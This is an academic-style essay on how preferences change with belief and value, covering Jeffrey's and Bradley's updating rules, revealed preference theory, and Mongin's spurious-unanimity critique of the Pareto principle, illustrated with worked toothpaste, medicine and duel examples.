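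Jeffrey's desirabilities reflect evidence as well as causes. They measure how good it would be to learn that something is true, rather than how good it would be to make it true, as Bradley (2007) explains in *The kinematics of belief and desire*. Suppose fluoride does nothing, but people who buy it also tend to visit the dentist. The shopper doesn't know whether she will go this year, and bases her 0.8 on the statistics for people who buy fluoride. Learning that she was going to use fluoride would be good news about her teeth, so its desirability is still 7. In Savage's table, the column for teeth that only fluoride keeps healthy would have a probability of 0, and plain would rank higher. Jeffrey's format thus groups instrumental preferences with preferences for good signs, like Tom's preference for a "Yes" from Judy.

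### Rankings of properties

Another approach is to derive the ranking of options from a ranking of their properties. In the model that Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose, a person compares options only by the properties she is paying attention to, which they call motivationally salient. A "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties. If *M* is the set of salient properties, and *M*(*x*) is the set of those that option *x* has, then

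*x* ≽ *y* in state *M* if and only if *M*(*x*) ≥ *M*(*y*)

where ≥ is the weighing relation.

For the toothpastes, let the properties be "protects teeth" and "tastes pleasant". Suppose the shopper ranks the possible combinations, from best to worst, as both, protection alone, pleasant taste alone, and neither. Fluoride protects and plain tastes pleasant, so she prefers fluoride when both properties are salient. If she has stopped thinking about her teeth, only taste is salient and she prefers plain. If neither property is salient, she is indifferent. The same weighing relation therefore gives a preference ordering for each set of salient properties. Dietrich and List describe someone who used to care whether food tasted rich and, after an attack of gallstones, considers only whether it is healthy. They also mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of voluntary and paid blood donation, which suggested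 that people who attend to the money may stop thinking about the good they are doing.

Dietrich and List's model covers only choices without uncertainty, so it has no probabilities. It represents the shopper's belief about fluoride in the list of each toothpaste's properties. When she accepts the study, we have to remove "protects teeth" from the fluoride toothpaste's list, and she then prefers plain for its taste. But a toothpaste either has the property or lacks it, so nothing in the model corresponds to the switching point of 0.6. The result also depends on which properties we list. If we list "contains fluoride" instead of "protects teeth", the belief about cavities is hidden in the weighing relation, which Dietrich and List treat as stable. Fluoride toothpaste would still contain fluoride after the study, so the model would still rank it first.

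The weighing relation is the obvious candidate for what is terminal in this model. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that it is a kind of preference from which the preferences over options derive, so a shift of attention doesn't change anything fundamental. They also doubt that the weighing relation is as stable as the model requires. They imagine a student, Paris, who ranks any course with a lot of mathematics below a course with no attractions. If that ranking stayed fixed, no shift of attention could make her prefer physics to a medical course with a great teacher and little mathematics, but people do sometimes come to love mathematics.

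Fenrong Liu's work starts from von Wright's remarks on reasons for preferences. *Von Wright's "the logic of preference" revisited* (Liu 2010) uses two-level models to treat these reasons together with changes in preference, and then studies how preference and belief are entangled. In an earlier version she developed with Dick de Jongh, a person ranks the properties themselves in a strict order of priority. To compare two options, we go down the list to the first property that only one of them has, and the person prefers that option. If protection comes before taste, the shopper will choose the toothpaste that protects her teeth, however disgusting it is. According to Dietrich and List, a preference changes in this version only when the priorities do, whereas in their own model it can change while the weighing relation stays the same.

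| Format | Where the belief is | What counts as terminal | What changes after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | Nowhere | Unmarked | Nothing, until someone supplies a new comparison |
| Savage | Probabilities of states | Utilities of consequences | A probability of 0.3 moves to another state |
| Jeffrey | Probabilities of worlds | Values of single worlds | The averages for most propositions |
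| Ranking of properties | The properties each option has | The weighing relation or the order of priority | Fluoride loses the property "protects teeth" |

### Conditional preferences and Jeffrey's rule

So far we have put the new probability into the formulas by hand. A theory of updating should explain how the new preferences follow from what the person has learned. Jeffrey's approach uses conditional preferences, which are the preferences someone has supposing that a given proposition is true. Bradley describes a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine supposing that his hosts are serving fish, and red supposing that they are serving meat. He has both preferences before he knows the menu, and they are not predictions of what he will want when he finds out. Once he has phoned to ask, he should adopt the conditional preference that fits the answer.

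We can split the shopper's 0.8 chance of keeping her teeth healthy with fluoride into two possibilities. Suppose she is 75% sure that fluoride works on teeth like hers, which would make the chance 0.9, and 25% sure that it does nothing, which would make it 0.5, the same as with plain. Her overall chance with fluoride is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Using fluoride has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 if it works and 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 if it doesn't, and the average is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. Using plain has a desirability of 5 in either case.

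The rule in Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that the utility of *X* after learning *A* equals the earlier utility of *A* and *X* together:

U*ₐ*(*X*) = U(*A* ∧ *X*)

If *A* is the proposition that fluoride does nothing, the new utility of using fluoride is the old utility of using it when it does nothing, which is 4. The new utility of using plain is 5. The shopper therefore already preferred plain if fluoride does nothing, and she learned from the study that it does nothing.

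The rule also covers beliefs that have nothing to do with what the toothpaste causes. Suppose the shopper learns that she will have a heavy cold all week and won't taste anything. Fluoride doesn't affect the cold, but its taste no longer counts against it, so its score for the week rises by 1. This belief is like the traveller's belief about the weather in Florida, and Jeffrey's rule applies to it in the same way as to the belief about cavities, by averaging over a smaller set of worlds.

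According to the Encyclopedia, the rule applies only when the person becomes certain of *A*, and it assumes that the values of the worlds themselves stay the same.

### Partial changes of belief

Most studies don't make anyone certain. Bradley extends Jeffrey's rule to cases in which someone's probabilities shift across a set of possibilities without any of them reaching 1. If the possibilities are *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, *v* is the old desirability and *q* the new probability, then the new desirability *w* is

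*w*(*X*) = Σ *v*(*X* ∧ *A*ᵢ) · *q*(*A*ᵢ | *X*) − *k*

The sum weights the old desirability of *X* under each possibility by the new probability of that possibility given *X*. The correction *k* is the same for every proposition, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose the study lowers the shopper's confidence that fluoride works from 0.75 to 0.5. Fluoride's score is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, and she still prefers it to plain, which scores 5. If her confidence falls to 0.2, fluoride's score is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8, and she prefers plain. She switches at a confidence of 0.25, where her chance of healthy teeth with fluoride is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same switching point as before.

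The correction comes from the idea that desirability measures the value of news. Bradley gives a fixed desirability to any proposition that is bound to be true, such as "either it will rain or it won't", because learning it is no news, and he scores everything else relative to that. If the shopper is equally likely to use either toothpaste, the fixed score is the average of 7 and 5, which is 6. When her confidence drops to 0.2, the same average falls to 4.9, so *k* is 4.9 − 6 = −1.1. Bradley interprets *k* as the amount by which the world has turned out better than expected, so here it has turned out 1.1 worse. Subtracting −1.1 gives fluoride a final score of 5.9 and plain 6.1. Plain's score has risen, although she has learned nothing about plain, because it now compares better with what she expects.

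For the same reason, Bradley disagrees with Jeffrey about what happens when someone does become certain of *A*. He would subtract the desirability of *A* from that of *A* and *X* together, then add back the fixed score. If the shopper learns that fluoride does nothing, Jeffrey's rule gives fluoride 4 and plain 5, whereas Bradley's gives 5.5 and 6.5. Both put plain ahead by 1, so they agree on what she should buy. Bradley argues from cases like that of a woman who decides to get fit and so comes to look forward to a long walk to work. Her attitude to phoning her mother, supposing that she walks, may not have changed. But Jeffrey measures that attitude by the desirability of walking and phoning together, which has risen because she now finds the walk more desirable.

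Learning can also give someone a preference where she had none. Suppose the shopper hasn't decided whether the taste lowers fluoride's score by 1 or 4. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain, Bradley represents such a person as a group of "avatars", each with definite attitudes, and counts her as preferring one option only if they all do. At a 0.8 chance of healthy teeth, fluoride scores 7 for one avatar and 4 for the other, while plain scores 5 for both. The avatars disagree, so she has no preference. If she learns that the chance is 0.95, fluoride scores 8.5 and 5.5, and she prefers it while still undecided about the taste.

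### When updating goes wrong

Jeffrey's and Bradley's rules both assume that conditional preferences stay fixed when only the probability of the condition changes. This seems reasonable for the shopper, since how much she would want fluoride if it worked shouldn't depend on how likely she thinks it is to work. But the way people learn something can affect them apart from what they learn. Bradley's examples are finding out the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, and discovering a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. Similarly, if the shopper learned that fluoride does nothing by needing a root canal, she might also come to care more about her teeth.

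Someone who updates one belief can also miss others that should change with it. Bradley imagines that some friends invite him to the seaside. He likes the seaside and his friends, but he would rather stay at home than go sailing, and they will sail if they can, so he declines. Then he hears on the radio that high waves are keeping all the boats in. If he changes only his belief about sailing, going to the seaside looks best. However, his friends are keen sailors who have probably heard the same news and stayed at home, and being at the seaside without them is the outcome he wants least, so he stays at home after all. Bradley breaks such reasoning into steps, but he doesn't think any general procedure can replace judgement about which beliefs ought to change.

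Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's model with Hansson's and objects that Bradley's is unrealistic and ignores relevant information about how similar the old and new preferences are. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Bradley has no measure of similarity that would force a person to make the smallest possible change. The lack of one may be a weakness when someone changes one preference for no stated reason and has to make the others consistent with it. It is more of an advantage for belief-dependent preferences, because the smallest change would have left the shopper preferring fluoride to charcoal.

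### Changes in what people value

The shopper might also have switched to plain toothpaste because she came to dislike the taste of fluoride more. Suppose she still thinks the chance of healthy teeth with fluoride is 0.8, but the taste now lowers its score by 4 instead of 1. Fluoride scores 8 − 4 = 4 and plain scores 5, the same as after the study. We can't tell from her choice between these two toothpastes whether a belief or a taste has changed.

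The two shoppers can be distinguished by other choices. If a shop starts selling a fluoride toothpaste with no taste, the shopper who went off the taste will prefer it to the plain one, by 8 to 5. The shopper who believed the study will be indifferent, since both toothpastes score 5. If a better study restores everyone's faith in fluoride, the shopper who believed the first study will go back to her old brand, while the other will stick to plain.

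Bradley's full formula can also record a change like the second one, because it has a separate term for how desirable each possibility has become. We can use that term to lower the score of every outcome that involves the taste of fluoride. But we have to supply the new preference ourselves, since the formula only works out what follows from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons for thinking that values change. Researchers have explained changes in behaviour by imitation, habit and parental influence. Appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones. Most adults remember losing interest in their favourite childhood activities, and it would be strange to claim that they had only learned new facts about those activities. It would also be hard to make sense of self-restraint or refining one's taste if a person's basic likes and dislikes never changed.

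Cadilhac and colleagues describe a smoker whose preferences change twice. At first she prefers smoking to not smoking, and prefers peace to being nagged by her friends. She comes to believe that she can't have both and decides that peace matters more, so she now prefers not to smoke. She still craves cigarettes, and would smoke if she couldn't have peace either way. Months later the craving has turned into an aversion, and she would rather not smoke whatever her friends do. This second change doesn't require any change in her beliefs. The same happens to people who become vegetarians for their health, miss bacon at first, and eventually lose the taste for it.

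Another of Cadilhac and colleagues' cases is harder to classify. A woman who prefers fish to soup tries a delicious soup and finds out that it contains turmeric, which she had never heard of. She now prefers soup with turmeric to any kind of fish. Jeffrey's rule can't describe what she learned, because she had no probability or utility for turmeric to update. Cadilhac and colleagues therefore want the list of possibilities to grow. They also criticise Liu's models for requiring the modeller to know every possibility in advance, even if the person being modelled doesn't.

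### Are changes of taste really changes of information?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, deny that any of these cases shows a change in basic tastes, and they would say the same of the engineering student who comes to love mathematics. In their view, everyone wants the same few basic goods, which people produce for themselves from things they buy. They attribute an apparent new taste to a change in what people must give up to produce one of these goods, or in what they know about producing it.

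Strohmaier and Messerli describe how Stigler and Becker explain even heroin addiction without a change in tastes. People want a good called euphoria, and heroin helps to produce it. Each dose also uses up a kind of capital, so the same amount of euphoria takes more heroin in future. If people's demand for euphoria doesn't fall much when its cost rises, they will use more and more heroin, although they want euphoria as much as they always did. Stigler and Becker explain habits and fashions in a similar way. On this account, the shopper who went off fluoride would still want the same comfort from brushing her teeth, but fluoride would have become a worse way to produce it.

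If Stigler and Becker are right, most of what people say they want for its own sake is a means to something else. Two people who disagreed about toothpaste, music or careers would have the same ends and differ only in their information and circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument persuaded economists to largely stop discussing changes of preference.

One objection is that Stigler and Becker have only renamed the phenomenon. Callahan, writing in Mises Daily in 2001, points out that they accept that someone may like chocolate ice cream one year and vanilla the next. They call this a change in "consumption capital", so by definition tastes never change. Stigler and Becker claim that no other approach is as general or as powerful, but Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a model in which tastes can change is more general, because fixed tastes are a special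 case of it. Stigler and Becker's remaining argument is that fixed tastes are simpler, but their hidden goods and stocks of capital weaken it. Dietrich and List add, and Strohmaier and Messerli agree, that to describe every change of preference as learning, we would have to credit people with beliefs and preferences about a huge number of finely distinguished alternatives, which is psychologically implausible.

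The rules for updating suggest a more precise test of whether new information alone can explain a change in preference. Before she reads the study, the shopper thinks there is a 75% chance that fluoride is worth 8 to her and a 25% chance that it is worth 4, so its score is now the average, 7. Someone who updates in Jeffrey's way may expect to change her mind, but she can't expect the score to go down on average, because if she did she would already have lowered it. People who give up bacon or cigarettes often expect to want them less in a year, and they are often right. New information alone can't explain a change they could predict. Stigler and Becker would have to attribute it to the stock of capital, which can shrink predictably.

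*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2009) treats the thesis as a question about how much each kind of model can explain. The most restrictive model lets only a person's information change, the next also lets her prior beliefs change, and the most permissive lets her fundamental desires change too. The toothpaste study fits the first model easily. The smoker whose craving becomes an aversion fits only the last, unless we assume she has a stock of capital that nobody has measured.

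## Should instrumental preferences be stored as conditional?

Someone who records a person's beliefs and ends separately can work out new preferences when news arrives, as with the toothpaste shopper. This takes more effort than writing down "fluoride over plain", so it is worthwhile only if the short note would fail in some way that matters. To store a preference as conditional is to write it down together with the proposition it depends on. Ron's would read "B over A, supposing that B is more likely to cure me". The argument for storing instrumental preferences this way has four premises:

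1. An instrumental preference matters only because of the end it serves and the belief that the means will serve it.
2. That belief can be false, and it can change.
3. A record that will guide later action should still be right after the belief changes.
4. A ranking of means alone will go out of date, because nothing in it shows which beliefs it depends on.

If the premises are true, a record that will guide later action should include the end and the belief. Hardly anyone would deny premise 2, but each of the others has exceptions or opponents.

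### Preferences and decisions

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) defends something close to premise 1, arguing that a bare preference gives nobody else a reason to act. A man who would rather read than do gymnastics can't claim more public money for libraries just by mentioning that preference, and has to say what is good about libraries.

Premise 1 is plausible for preferences but not for decisions such as refusals, votes or promises, which a record should keep as the person gave them. Mongin points out that strategic voters might unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them rank last. The result would be legitimate because they voted for it, whatever they preferred. Similarly, if Ron refuses to take medicine A, a nurse shouldn't give it to him on the grounds that he wants to recover and A is the better means, because his refusal counts even if it rests on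 a mistake.

Conditional records can also go out of date, though for a different reason. A means can become an end, as mathematics did for the engineering student. If his university still had a note saying he wanted mathematics only for his career, it might drop him from the course after he had come to love it.

### When the reason is worth keeping

People rarely work out what to do from their ultimate ends. A shopper remembers that fluoride is the toothpaste to buy, so she doesn't have to think about her teeth in every shop. The expected loss from relying on a remembered ranking is the probability that it has become wrong, multiplied by what the person loses by following it. After the study, fluoride scores 4 and plain scores 5, so the shopper loses 1 by buying fluoride. If the chance of such a study before her next purchase is 2%, her expected loss is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, which may be less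 than the trouble of remembering her reasons. If a laboratory is testing Ron's sample and there is an even chance that the test will show A to be the better medicine by 80, his expected loss is 0.5 × 80 = 40.

A simpler option is to keep the ranking and add the point at which it would reverse. The shopper's note would read "fluoride over plain, as long as the chance of healthy teeth with fluoride is above 0.6". She can ignore the condition until she hears something about fluoride. However, the 0.6 threshold is based on a 0.5 chance with plain toothpaste. If a better plain toothpaste raised that chance to 0.75, fluoride would need a chance above 0.85, and she could choose the wrong toothpaste by following the note.

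Premise 3 matters less if someone can ask Ron again. A nurse who gets the laboratory's result while he is awake can tell him and write down his new preference. A conditional record is more useful when he is unconscious, or when a machine makes too many choices on his behalf to consult him about each one. Anyone using such a record also has to decide whether to follow the facts before Ron has accepted them, a question that informed-preference theories address.

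### Preferences made up on the spot

The decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it instead of retrieving one from memory, and that how they construct it depends on the task. Someone with many options and little time may eliminate options based on one attribute, but may compare several attributes when there are only two options. If the researchers are right, there may be no stored end and belief behind a preference to record.

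Suppose the shopper tells an interviewer that she chose fluoride toothpaste to protect her teeth, when she actually chose it because the tube was blue. Storing her preference as conditional on fluoride protecting teeth would be the same mistake as recording a medical belief as the reason for a patient's choice when the patient was keeping a promise.

But this objection also applies to single rankings. If another question would have led her to express a different preference about fluoride, then "fluoride over plain" isn't a safe record either. It may help to ask her directly what she would buy if fluoride did nothing. She may construct that answer too, but at least it is about the case in which someone will need her answer.

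### Leaving the reasons out

Many economists would say they don't need to record reasons, because revealed preference theory equates preference with choice. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this "mindless economics" in 2008, arguing that economic models are about choices, not the mental processes behind them.

One complaint about this approach is that it explains nothing, because "she chose fluoride since she prefers it" would only mean that she chooses it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can also explain by bringing many different choices under one pattern. Vredenburgh (2024), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, adds that such preferences can explain choices causally in some conditions, for instance when many different mental states could produce the same behaviour. This is probably true for a supermarket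 predicting how a price rise will affect sales of fluoride toothpaste. Its customers buy the toothpaste for many different reasons, and the supermarket can predict their response without knowing those reasons.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the theory has survived criticism from philosophers such as Daniel Hausman. Hausman mainly objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so we can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. In an example from Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly thinks it is closed. Someone who recorded only where they ate would send Tony back to Napoli the next day, even though he prefers Vesuvio.

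Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) answers that the theory can account for beliefs in how it describes the options. Tony chose from the restaurants he thought were open, so his choice doesn't show that he likes Pizza Vesuvio less. Thoma accepts that this requires a limited appeal to mental states, but argues that preference can still be a matter of behaviour.

This may be a good defence of the economists' method, but the short record would still be inadequate. Ron's options would become "a medicine that I think has a 0.8 chance of curing me" and "a medicine that I think has a 0.3 chance". After the laboratory's result, he faces chances of 0.9 and 0.1, which he has never chosen between. To predict that he will choose the 0.9 chance, we have to assume that he prefers a better chance of recovery, so we need to know his end. Hausman similarly argues that someone's vote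 between two earlier candidates helps to predict her vote between two new ones only if it is evidence of the policies and personalities she prefers.

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends the opposing view that beliefs and preferences are as real as the unobservable entities of physics, such as electrons. The argument for conditional records doesn't need a claim this strong. Guala regards preferences as belief-dependent dispositions that may have many causes, and a nurse could hold this view and still write down what Ron's choice depends on. Premise 4 fails only when the relevant beliefs stay the same, as the supermarket can usually assume when it changes a price.

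### Attitudes to risk

Even a complete list of someone's ends and beliefs may not determine which means she prefers. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) discusses an example by the economist Maurice Allais in which a person chooses between lotteries with 100 tickets.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
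| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A, because it makes them rich for certain, and C to D, because it offers a much larger prize for a slightly smaller chance of winning. No utilities for the three sums of money can produce both preferences. A and B pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, so B has the higher expected utility only if

0.11 · U($1 million) > 0.10 · U($5 million) + 0.01 · U($0)

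C and D also pay the same on those tickets, and C has the higher expected utility only if the inequality is reversed. So a record of only the probabilities and the utilities of the sums would get one of the preferences wrong.

We might say that such a person wants certainty for its own sake, so that the gamble as a whole is one of her ends and not merely a means to money. Alternatively, she may care only about money, but combine the possible sums in some way other than averaging their utilities. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that we should judge how well people pursue their ends by their more basic desires, not by their preferences among the options. On this view, the same desires may permit several rankings of options, and the standard rules of decision theory bind only people who also want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. A record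 of ends and beliefs would then also have to include the person's attitude to risk, or the ranking itself.

The example is also a problem for the idea that a record should "still be right" after a belief changes. Suppose that Frieda, who has these preferences, will choose between C and D after hearing whether the winning ticket is between 90 and 100. Beforehand, she would rather end up with C, and would even pay something to commit herself to it. If she hears that the ticket is in that range, she faces a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She takes the million, which amounts to choosing D. Someone choosing on her behalf could follow her earlier plan or her later preference, and her utilities for money don't determine which is right.

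Frieda's preferences still depend on her beliefs about the tickets, and she would reconsider if she learned that someone had rigged the draw. So her case is a reason to store other information in addition to ends and beliefs, rather than in place of the beliefs.

### Agreement based on opposite beliefs

Beliefs can matter even if nobody changes their mind, for example when a government has to act on the preferences of many people. According to the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Economists usually treat this as one of their least controversial principles. Mongin objects that it doesn't distinguish between people who agree for the same reasons and people who agree for conflicting reasons, which he calls "spurious unanimity".

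Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions, whose people are considering a bridge to a fast-growing, westernised neighbour. Some want the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign products and people that the old way of life will disappear. The rest love the old way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little more convenience and no other change. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge if the people agree. All the people prefer the bridge, but Mongin thinks this gives the organisation no reason to build it.

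For example, suppose one person gives an event a 0.7 chance and another gives it 0.3. The first values modern life at 1 and traditional life at 0, and the second does the reverse. A project that brings modern life if the event happens and traditional life if it doesn't has an expected utility of 0.7 for both of them. A project that does the opposite has an expected utility of 0.3 for both. They agree that the first project is better because their differences over the probability and the values offset each other. Mongin proves that in Savage's theory there are infinitely many cases of such agreement whenever two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of consequences in opposite ways.

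Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Call them Arthur and Basil. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and no duel at 0, and each believes that he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At exactly 85%, each expects

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10

from the duel, so both prefer it to no duel. But they can't both be right about their chances. If *q* is the probability that Arthur wins, Arthur's expected utility is *q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 5, and Basil's is (1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 1 − 6*q*. These always add up to −4.

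| Shared belief that Arthur wins | Arthur's expected utility | Basil's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | −4.10 | −4 |
| 0.50 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.15 | −4.10 | 0.10 | −4 |

Arthur expects to gain from fighting only if *q* is above 5/6, and Basil only if it is below 1/6, so under any shared belief at least one of them expects to lose. These thresholds are the same whatever units we use for each man's utility, so the argument doesn't require comparing Arthur's utility with Basil's. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that society should stop it.

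If we had recorded only "duel over no duel" for each man, they would seem to agree. We can see the conflict only if we record their beliefs and utilities separately. Their case supports premise 4 more strongly than Ron's does, because if we asked Arthur and Basil again, they would both repeat that they want to fight.

### Repairing the Pareto principle

The problem affects every rule for combining preferences of this kind. Mongin describes a theorem about a group and an observer who tries to respect the group's unanimous preferences. The members and the observer all satisfy Savage's axioms. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and utilities, the observer has to adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, no observer can meet the conditions.

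Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by applying the principle only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utilities are then a weighted combination of the individuals' utilities, and that society's probabilities are a weighted combination of the individuals' probabilities. With equal weights, society would give Arthur a 0.5 chance of winning. It would value either man's victory at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so it would prefer no duel. Because their method combines beliefs and utilities separately, it requires the two-part record that the argument recommends.

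It also assumes that each person has exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who are unsure which of several probabilities to use. Even if they all have the same set of probabilities in mind, a version of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting everyone's tastes.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a smaller change to the principle. They say a society should approve a trade only if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs. There must also be some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which all of them would still prefer the trade.

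They compare two trades with the same arithmetic. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. An apple is worth two bananas to Alice, and a banana is worth two apples to Bob, so Alice trades her banana for Bob's apple and both are better off. Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, so they bet their dollars on it. Each expects to end up with 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 dollars instead of 1. In both trades, one person's utility is 2/3 of the first good plus 1/3 of the second, and the other's is the reverse. In the bet, the two goods are a dollar if oil costs more than $100 and a dollar if it doesn't. The fractions represent tastes for fruit in the first trade but beliefs about oil in the second. Whatever the true chance, Ann and Bill's expected payouts add up to $2, so they wouldn't both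 want to bet if they agreed on the chance.

People with different beliefs can still pass the test. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 0.9 chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 0.3, but offers to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. His expected gain is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Barry would gain on average at any chance above 1/6, and Agnes at any chance above 0, so any shared estimate above 1/6 would support the deal.

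A regulator could use this test without finding out what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine that a pension fund and a bank must produce one set of probabilities under which a proposed swap benefits both, given an attitude to risk that the regulator specifies for each. For this purpose, keeping beliefs out of the utilities matters more than recording the beliefs.

### Objections to the repairs

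Adding an unlikely possibility can let a bad choice pass the test. Suppose we add to the duel a state of the world in which fighting brings both men eternal bliss. Neither believes in it, but if both did, both would want to fight, so the duel would pass. Gilboa and colleagues admit that users of their test must choose carefully which states to include. A rival proposal by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoids the problem by considering only mixtures of the beliefs that people actually hold. Gilboa and colleagues reply that once we know some of the people are wrong, we can't rule out that all of them are.

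Agreement in beliefs can mislead as well. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, from which two people each draw a ball, look at it secretly and put it back. Suppose 5% of the balls are white, and an observer asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person had only a 5% chance of doing the same, so he says that an even total is unlikely. If both people say this, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly two and she should reject the belief they share. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) reports that Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this "complementary ignorance", and that it also affects the restricted principle from the duel paper. To handle such cases, a record would need to include the evidence behind each belief.

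Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, objects to any interference with such bets when both adults understand that they are trading only because their beliefs differ and nobody else suffers. He thinks beliefs are as personal as tastes. This is an argument for letting people decide, and one can accept it and still deny that Ann and Bill's agreement shows the bet is good for both of them.

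Duffie also objects that choices alone don't reveal whether people differ in beliefs or in tastes, which was the problem with the clerk's toothpaste table too. Ann behaves exactly like someone who thinks the two oil prices equally likely but values a dollar at 4/3 if oil is expensive and 2/3 if it is cheap, since multiplying each value by 1/2 gives the same 2/3 and 1/3. She might heat her house with oil and want the money to cover her bills, which would make the bet a form of insurance. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who has to fill in a two-part record from choices alone, but not for someone who can ask Ann how she heats her house.

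Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, prove that three reasonable-looking conditions force a regulator to allow every trade that all the parties want. The regulator must allow trades between people with the same beliefs, it must allow several such trades side by side, and if it allows two unrelated trades together, it must allow each of them alone. To apply these conditions to the oil bet, add Cai, who shares Ann's belief but will be short of money if oil is cheap, and Djal, who shares Bill's belief but will be short if it is expensive. Ann can insure Cai, and Bill can insure Djal. By the first two conditions, the regulator must allow both trades together. They leave all four people with the same money as if Ann had bet against Bill and Cai had traded with Djal, so by the third condition, the regulator must allow Ann's bet with Bill.

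Crès and Tvede point out that the no-betting test violates the second condition, which concerns side-by-side trades. A regulator could also reject the last step, which depends on considering only how much money each person gains or loses. If the regulator also recorded who had traded with whom, Ann's bet with Bill would not be among the trades it had allowed.

Separating beliefs from utilities doesn't remove every conflict either. In another version of Mongin's bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics are glad enough to see the old way of life go that they put up with the poor being more comfortable, while sentimentalists are glad enough for the poor that they put up with losing the old way of life. The two groups have the same beliefs and both prefer to have the bridge, but their ends are opposed. We could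 discover this only from a record of what each group wants the bridge for.

### How many conditions to keep

Some economists accept the Pareto principle for final outcomes but not for uncertain prospects. Mongin reports the criticism that no outcome is final, since each leads to further uncertain consequences. A person's ends also have further consequences, which can affect whether he wants them. Ron wants to recover, but he wouldn't if his recovery would cause a disaster like the black hole in Yudkowsky's example. Hausman observes that even a preference for two scoops of ice cream over one depends on what the person has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream will drip on his suit. If the only things people want unconditionally are complete possible worlds, then nearly every preference is conditional, and nobody could write down all the conditions.

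Ron's preference for B then differs only in degree from his preference for recovery. A lab finding could reverse his preference for B tomorrow, while only something bizarre would reverse his preference for recovery. A condition is worth recording if the chance that it will fail, multiplied by the harm from not noticing, is greater than the effort of tracking it. By this standard, Ron's nurse should write down his belief about B and leave out black holes.

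This standard doesn't always require a condition for instrumental preferences, and it sometimes requires one for non-instrumental preferences. Most people prefer clean water to dirty water partly to stay healthy, but no likely discovery would change their minds, so storing the ranking alone is enough. The traveller's non-instrumental preference for a warm week in Florida should be stored with a note about the weather, because the next forecast could reverse it.

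## Informed-preference theories

Ron would ask for medicine A if he had the laboratory's information. Many economists and philosophers think this hypothetical request is a better guide to what is good for him than his actual request. They disagree about how to work out what a person would want with better information, and about whether to correct his ends as well as his means.

### Harsanyi's theory

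Harsanyi wants welfare economics and ethics to define people's utility by their informed preferences, not by the actual preferences they express in choices and statements. He calls an actual preference mistaken if it conflicts with the informed one.

Harsanyi also sets aside what he calls spurious preferences. Some neurotics wash their hands over and over for no obvious reason, and he thinks they are giving in to a compulsion, against their true preferences. Other people pretend to have fashionable tastes until they believe it themselves. He puts John Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass in the same group. Harsanyi reasons that the more pointless a pursuit looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. This rule is risky because it would let an observer disqualify a preference just for being strange.

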